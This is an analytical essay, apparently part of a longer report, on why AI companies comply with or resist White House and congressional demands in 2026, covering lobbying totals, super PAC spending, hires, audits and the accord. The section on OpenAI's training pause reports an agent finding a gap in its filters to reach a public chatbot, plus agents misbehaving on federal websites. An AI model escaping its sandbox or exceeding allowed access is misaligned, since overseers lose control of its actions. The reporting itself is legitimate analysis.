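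A company risks little by saying it wants regulation when nothing is likely to pass, and it may gain by looking responsible to customers and worried voters. Its actions in support of a particular bill are more useful evidence. These might include sending its chief executive to persuade undecided members, offering legal text or spending money on campaigns, and they are stronger evidence if the company gives something up.

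Anthropic worked hardest for a law on chips. It sent Amodei to Congress, endorsed three named bills and left a trade group that could have helped it on other issues. It also took the opposite side from Nvidia, a major supplier of AI chips. Anthropic clearly called for independent safety tests, but there is less evidence that it worked as hard for a specific safety bill.

Altman gave up scarce time for his June meetings in Washington, but he used them to promote OpenAI's own plan. Supporting a general plan lets a company take credit for wanting oversight and later object to the details of any bill. If OpenAI had publicly endorsed the FRONTIER Act and asked Johnson to schedule a vote, that would have been much better evidence that it wanted the law.

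Nvidia had an easier task in opposing the GAIN AI Act than Anthropic had in seeking a law, because a bill has to pass every stage and its opponents need to stop it at only one. A similar amount of lobbying can therefore achieve less for a company that wants new rules than for one that wants none, and a bill's failure does not prove that its corporate supporters were insincere.

Supporting safety rules will carry more political risk for AI companies in 2027. Maria Cantwell, who is in line to replace Cruz as chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, opposes a light-touch approach and does not want to override state laws if the federal standard is too weak. Democrats will still need a few Republican votes to end debate in the Senate, and Trump's signature. But if Cantwell's committee approves a bill with compulsory tests and no preemption of state laws, OpenAI and Anthropic will have to decide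 whether they want those tests enough to lobby for them against the president.

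## Why do companies give way or resist, and would they have acted anyway?

The same demand can barely affect one company and threaten another's whole business, so the companies' reactions partly reflect how much each had to lose. That doesn't explain why Anthropic, which had as much at stake in 2026 as any of its rivals, still refused officials twice. It also doesn't show whether the companies that gave way would have done the same without being asked.

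### What each company has to lose

| Company | What it needs from the executive branch | What it needs from Congress | Who else it has to please |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Lenient handling of two antitrust cases; cloud contracts | Mild AI and child-safety laws | Advertisers, cloud customers, staff |
| Meta | Lenient handling of an antitrust suit | Mild child-safety laws | Advertisers, parents |
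| OpenAI | Freedom to release models; data-centre permits | One national AI law | ChatGPT users, investors, staff |
| Anthropic | Freedom to release models; an end to the Pentagon's designation | Safety rules it can live with; limits on chip exports | Business customers, staff, future shareholders |
| xAI | SpaceX's rocket contracts | Few inquiries into Musk's businesses | SpaceX's shareholders |
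| Nvidia | Export licences | Mild chip-export laws | The cloud companies that buy its chips |

Antitrust law gives leverage mostly to the executive branch, because the Justice Department and the FTC decide whether to bring a case, settle it or appeal. Google has lost two cases to the Justice Department, over search in 2024 and over advertising technology in 2025. The FTC sued Meta in 2020 over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. According to Kahn, Zuckerberg tried and failed to get Trump to drop that suit.

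Younger companies have started to worry about antitrust too. Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* that AI labs lobbied on the subject in the third quarter of 2026. One possible reason is that competition law restricts agreements between rivals, so developers that promise each other to slow down could be breaking it.

Both the White House and Congress can use chips and permits as leverage over companies. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* reports that export controls cost Nvidia an estimated $50 billion of sales in China, and that OpenAI wants White House support for Stargate, its planned network of data centres. The Commerce Department can grant a chip licence in a day, but Congress can forbid sales that the department would allow.

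A company planning a share sale has more to lose from a quarrel with either branch. Anthropic published its prospectus on October 26, 2026. The same day, Axios reported that the FTC had demanded testimony from the company's executives, according to *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In the prospectus, Anthropic warns that some bills in Congress could nationalise frontier AI or force developers to shut it down. Investors who want the company to be less confrontational may not get their way, because its seven co-founders will control 50.1 percent of shareholder votes.

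Employees and customers can push companies to resist. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group that supports AI regulation from the right, told Kahn that if Anthropic changed its stance, it might alienate its staff and some of the consumers who had switched to Claude because of that stance. AI researchers are scarce and can easily find work elsewhere. Google's management had less to fear from the nearly 600 employees who objected to its Pentagon deal, since they were well under 1 percent of its workforce.

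Steinhauser thought Anthropic was acting in line with its brand and accepting the consequences, but had also underestimated how much relationships and money matter in Washington. Anthropic's response to punishment helps to separate principle from misjudgment. It kept its two contract exclusions after the Pentagon designated it a security risk and was still in court seven months later, which looks like principle. Misjudgment probably explains more of its refusal in the Fable dispute, because within three weeks it built the filter officials wanted, even though it thought the weakness was minor.

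### Lobbying

Companies have to disclose each quarter how much they spend on federal lobbying, what they lobbied about and which parts of the government they contacted. The figures below come from two 2026 Axios articles, *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* and *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights*.

| Company | January to March 2026 | April to June 2026 |
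|---|---|---|
| Meta | $7.1 million | $5.99 million |
| Google | $2.9 million | $3.57 million |
| Anthropic | $1.6 million | Nearly $2 million |
| OpenAI | $1 million | $1.2 million |

Anthropic spent more on lobbying in those six months than in all of 2025. By the second quarter it was spending more than Nvidia, a far larger company (Stan 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*). The increase continued from July to September, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 61 percent more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, an investigation by the government watchdog POGO. POGO's totals seem to be broader than the ones Axios and Stan used, so they aren't fully comparable with the figures in the table. Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter and remained the biggest spender among the large technology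 companies.

In the second quarter, Anthropic's lobbyists met lawmakers from both chambers and officials at the White House, Commerce and the Treasury. Other AI companies were already lobbying both branches in 2025, when their lobbyists also visited the Defense and Justice Departments, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). The disclosures show which bodies a company lobbied, but not how much it spent on each or how many meetings it held there.

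### Gifts to the president

Some technology executives have also given money to Trump's campaign groups and pet projects. According to Kahn, Zuckerberg gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, and Meta helped pay for the $300 million White House ballroom. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, became the largest single donor to MAGA Inc., Trump's main campaign group. He and his wife, Anna, gave it $25 million.

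In a message to staff that leaked in March 2026, Amodei wrote that the administration disliked Anthropic because the company had not donated to Trump or given him "dictator-style" praise, had supported regulation and had held to its red lines. He later apologised for the tone. Amodei had an interest in this account because it flatters Anthropic and makes OpenAI look bad, but Kahn thought it was probably right.

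OpenAI's experience suggests that gifts win a company warmer treatment but don't protect it from restrictions. Nobody in the administration attacked OpenAI the way officials attacked Anthropic, but the White House still limited the launch of GPT-5.6. The Brockmans gave personally, so their gifts are weaker evidence of what OpenAI itself was trying to do.

### The rival campaign groups

AI money also went into the midterm elections through super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on a campaign if they do not coordinate with the candidate. These AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Most of the money came from two networks with opposite aims.

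Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and the Brockmans are also among its biggest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards and gets much of its money from Anthropic, which gave $40 million in two donations to the group Public First Action (Earle, 2026, *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*). Amodei personally gave $1 million to a super PAC that supports regulation (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*).

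The two networks spent most heavily in the Democratic primary for a Manhattan House seat, where Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law, was a candidate. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to Stan. The Intercept's total was slightly lower, at $21.3 million, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Bores lost in June, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Bores said the spending had drawn attention to AI as an issue.

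After the primaries the groups became more cautious. By late October, only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, according to The Intercept's count. Two groups linked to Leading the Future spent the most on such a race, $4.8 million in support of Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". On the same night, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

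Crypto groups, which spent even more, also did badly. The side that crypto and AI groups backed lost nine of the first 12 competitive races with a result, according to *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) argued that crypto groups' influence in Congress rests largely on lawmakers' fear of their money, and that the losses weakened it. The same should be true of the AI groups. A legislator who watched $4.8 million fail in South Carolina has less reason to worry about the next threat. Leading the Future has just over $20 million left, but Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

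### Politically useful hires

Several companies hired people with good connections to Trump. Meta put Dana White, a Trump loyalist, on its board and promoted the Republican Joel Kaplan to run global affairs. It also brought in Dina Powell McCormick, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, came from Democratic politics, but Trump's circle admired his work for the crypto industry. In July 2026 OpenAI also hired Dean Ball, who had written the White House's AI Action Plan, according to The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026).

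Anthropic at first hired several of Biden's AI officials, including Ben Buchanan, who had helped design export controls that Trump later scrapped. In March 2025 it also stopped using two law firms because they had settled with Trump. After the Pentagon dispute began, it hired Ballard Partners, a lobbying firm with close ties to Trump's circle, and recruited Republicans such as Chris Liddell, a former White House deputy chief of staff. This timing suggests that the dispute caused the change in hiring. Anthropic kept its lawsuits and contract exclusions when it made these hires, so it changed who dealt with the White House more than it changed its position.

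### Why spending does not show obedience

Companies often lobby hardest when they disagree with the government. Anthropic spent $1.6 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, the quarter in which it refused the Pentagon's terms. That was more than four times as much as a year earlier. It talked to lawmakers about the subjects of the dispute, which were procurement, supply-chain risk and acceptable use policies. Congress did not publicly intervene. Lobbying totals would be a misleading measure of compliance here, because Anthropic's spending rose as it became less compliant.

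A company can also get what it wants from one branch of government while the other works against it. Nvidia raised its lobbying budget from $640,000 to $4.9 million in 2025, and its chief executive met Trump several times. Trump relaxed the limits on its sales to China in July and again in December. The spending may have helped, though Trump had his own reasons to want the sales. But it did not stop Congress from writing new chip limits a year later.

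Lobbying totals are too small to show whom a company is loyal to. Eleven large technology companies spent $20 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, according to an analysis quoted by Fortune (2026). Companies that spend tens of billions of dollars on data centres can easily afford to lobby everyone. Spending is better evidence of which decisions a company cares about, and the subjects it reports lobbying on show this better than the totals do.

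### Fear of punishment

A company that complies out of fear should accept requests it dislikes, and do so more readily after officials have punished a rival. OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6 fits this pattern well. The company disliked letting officials approve individual customers but agreed to it two weeks after the order against Anthropic.

Industry representatives have also described being afraid. The Next Web summarises a Politico report from late June in which a policy adviser to several frontier labs said the labs seemed to be "walking on eggshells" with the White House. Companies worried that if they lobbied too hard for clear rules, officials might respond with export controls. This is direct evidence of intimidation, but it comes from anonymous people who wanted the rules changed and had some reason to exaggerate. Fear also did not stop all public criticism. OpenAI criticised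 the customer approvals publicly on the day it accepted them, and a trade group that represents leading AI companies complained on the record about "an ad hoc process".

If the companies were afraid, their silence does not necessarily mean consent, because a developer that raises no objection to a request may agree with it or may have decided that objecting is dangerous. Record lobbying budgets do not rule out fear, since a frightened company can hire more lobbyists and tell them to avoid confrontation.

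Fear of Anthropic's fate cannot explain xAI's deal with the Pentagon, because xAI agreed to it before Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum.

### Agreement with the request

Officials sometimes ask for what a company already wanted to do. The best evidence of this is that the company acted before the request or continued after officials dropped it. Anthropic kept Mythos from the public before any official is known to have asked it to. OpenAI rewrote its guidance on political neutrality five months before Trump's "woke AI" order.

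The White House's short-lived request to keep new models from British testers is a rare chance to see how companies act once a request ends. If OpenAI and Anthropic quickly resume sharing models early, they were probably only following the request, but if they keep holding models back, they had reasons of their own.

A company may also agree with the government only in part. Shortly before he joined OpenAI, Ball said that the administration's security concerns were "100 percent legitimate" but that it was probably overreacting. A company with that view would willingly accept government testing but would accept a list of approved customers only under pressure.

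### Avoiding a stricter law

A company may also accept a mild demand to make a harsher one less likely. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements in May 2026, when the White House was considering compulsory reviews. Meta's leading role in the September accord also fits this explanation, since Zuckerberg drafted a voluntary text while several safety bills were before Congress.

This explanation weakened for OpenAI and Anthropic during 2026. By late June, executives at frontier companies told Politico that the White House's improvised controls did more damage than anything Biden had proposed. A law could protect these companies as well as burden them, because it would limit what officials could demand. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, told Axios that it was hard to build with "a moving target".

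Anthropic's draft bill shows both motives. The company circulated it to a few congressional offices in October, according to Lau and colleagues. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court before blocking a model, and could block one only if it created an imminent risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. A court hearing would have given Anthropic a chance to contest the Fable directive before it took effect. But the draft would also have overridden California's frontier safety law, which Anthropic had endorsed a year earlier.

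Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, said the draft could make dangerous models harder to block than under current law. Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied that the company would change the wording on state laws and reconsider the risk thresholds. Criticism from safety advocates prompted this response, without any request from the White House or Congress.

### Accidents, courts, states and foreign regulators

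The remaining explanation is that something outside the White House and Congress forced the change. Lawsuits and state attorneys general did more than Senate hearings to make chatbots safer for teenagers. State laws also led OpenAI to support a national law modelled on them.

American officials may get credit for safety work that companies did because of European rules. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks developers of the most powerful models to assess severe risks, report serious incidents and, in many cases, use independent outside evaluators. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety, and Meta refused to sign. A company that builds a safety process to follow the code can offer the same process to the US government with little extra work.

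The table sets the explanations against some of the main cases.

| What companies did | Best explanation | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms | Agreement | SpaceX had large defence contracts to protect |
| OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's terms | Agreement, with some fear | It had opposed Anthropic's designation and won some limits of its own |
| Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to government testing | Avoiding compulsory review | Google and Microsoft had promised in 2023 to share information on risks |
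| OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 | Fear of an order | It already expected to stagger the launch |
| Six companies signed the White House accord | Avoiding a stricter law | Trump already opposed such a law |
| OpenAI introduced parental controls | A lawsuit | A Senate inquiry into Meta had drawn attention to the issue |
| OpenAI paused training in September 2026 | An accident | Some lawmakers were already asking for a pause |

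### OpenAI's training pause

On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web found a gap in the filters and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped the training run, and on September 25 it also paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. In its safety case, the written argument that the work was safe, OpenAI had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. OpenAI said it would resume once it had confirmed the fix and tested the system further, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The pause ended on October 1.

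The White House did not want a slowdown. Trump told reporters that week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). OpenAI's pause therefore went against what the president had just said, and there is no report that he punished the company. But his remark was about national policy, not an instruction to OpenAI, so the pause is weak evidence of defiance.

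The details of the pause fit the accident shortly before it better than they fit pressure from Congress, though Congress is a better candidate. Bernie Sanders had asked OpenAI in August to stop developing new models, but the pause lasted only six days and covered the models and uses that depended on the broken safeguard. OpenAI had also paused training in July, shortly after another accident, the attack on Hugging Face, and before any member of Congress is known to have written to it about that attack.

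The pause was also expensive. OpenAI's $50 billion computing budget for 2026 is about $137 million a day, so six idle days would cost about $820 million. The real cost was surely much lower, because ChatGPT kept running and OpenAI could use some of the machines for other work. Still, a company in a close race would need a serious reason to stop training its best models.

Political pressure may have affected how OpenAI handled the pause. The company announced it five days after the incident and hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. A public pause made that news look better. Without lawmakers and reporters watching, OpenAI might have repaired the filters quietly or paused fewer projects. An internal record of what its engineers recommended on September 20 would help show how far the pause was made for technical reasons.

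### Outside audits, from Congress and from the White House

Outside audits offer the nearest thing to a controlled comparison between the branches. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, would require large developers to pay for one every year. The White House accord of September 29 also included a promise of independent audits. Six companies signed the accord within about a week of seeing a draft, while none is known to have endorsed the bill. This difference may not mean that developers are more willing to agree to something because the president, rather than Congress, is asking.

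But developers are asked to sign an accord, whereas a bill does not need their consent. They can at most endorse the bill, and they rarely have to take a position before it gets a vote. So staying silent about a bill that is stuck in committee is not the same as refusing to sign an accord at a lunch with the president.

| | FRONTIER Act | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote it | Six House members | Zuckerberg, with help from Huang and officials |
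| Work required | A yearly audit; for the largest developers, a licensed verifier as well | An outside auditor, with no set scope |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million a day | None of its own |
| Publication | A summary and a redacted report | Not required |
| Benefit to the company | Relief from some state laws | Goodwill, and an argument against stricter rules |
| When it takes effect | Only if Congress passes it | First deadline three months after signing |

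The difference in cost alone could produce this pattern. Suppose the accord's audit would cost Tamarack, the hypothetical developer, $2 million a year. The bill's audits and verifier would cost $15 million a year, and Tamarack also sees a 5 percent chance each year of a $100 million penalty, which brings the expected cost to $20 million. If Tamarack is willing to pay up to $10 million a year for an audit, it will sign the accord and stay quiet about the bill. It would do the same if Congress had written the accord and the White House had written the bill. Relief from state laws could reverse the result only if Tamarack valued it at more than $10 million a year.

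The accord also came at a better time than the bill. The sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. By the time of the lunch, Anthropic had reported its own incidents, OpenAI's agents had misbehaved on government websites, and the leading labs had endorsed a slowdown. By then, promising outside audits was more useful to the companies, regardless of who asked.

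The signers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had also accepted outside evaluation under the European code more than a year before either text existed, although the code allows exceptions. Meta, by contrast, refused the European code and then drafted the American accord. The accord was shorter, had no regulator behind it and let Meta choose its own auditor, so Meta may have cared more about the terms than about which government was asking.

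Anthropic's draft bill is further evidence that frontier developers do not simply prefer the White House to Congress. The bill would make outside evaluation of frontier models compulsory. The evaluators would have to register with Commerce and would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. Anthropic was asking Congress for this requirement two or three weeks after signing a voluntary accord, although safety advocates thought its bill was weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

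So far, only the White House has made a voluntary audit request and only Congress has made a compulsory one. If companies respond differently, the cause could be either the branch that made the request or whether it was compulsory. Isolating the effect of the branch would require a voluntary request from Congress or a compulsory one from the White House.

Democrats could set up a fairer test in 2027. If the six signers voluntarily give the SI Force their auditors' reports, a House committee could ask for copies on the same confidential terms, without a subpoena. The reports would already exist, so sending copies would take almost no work. If the companies still refused, the reason would probably be who was asking, or a fear that the committee would leak the reports.
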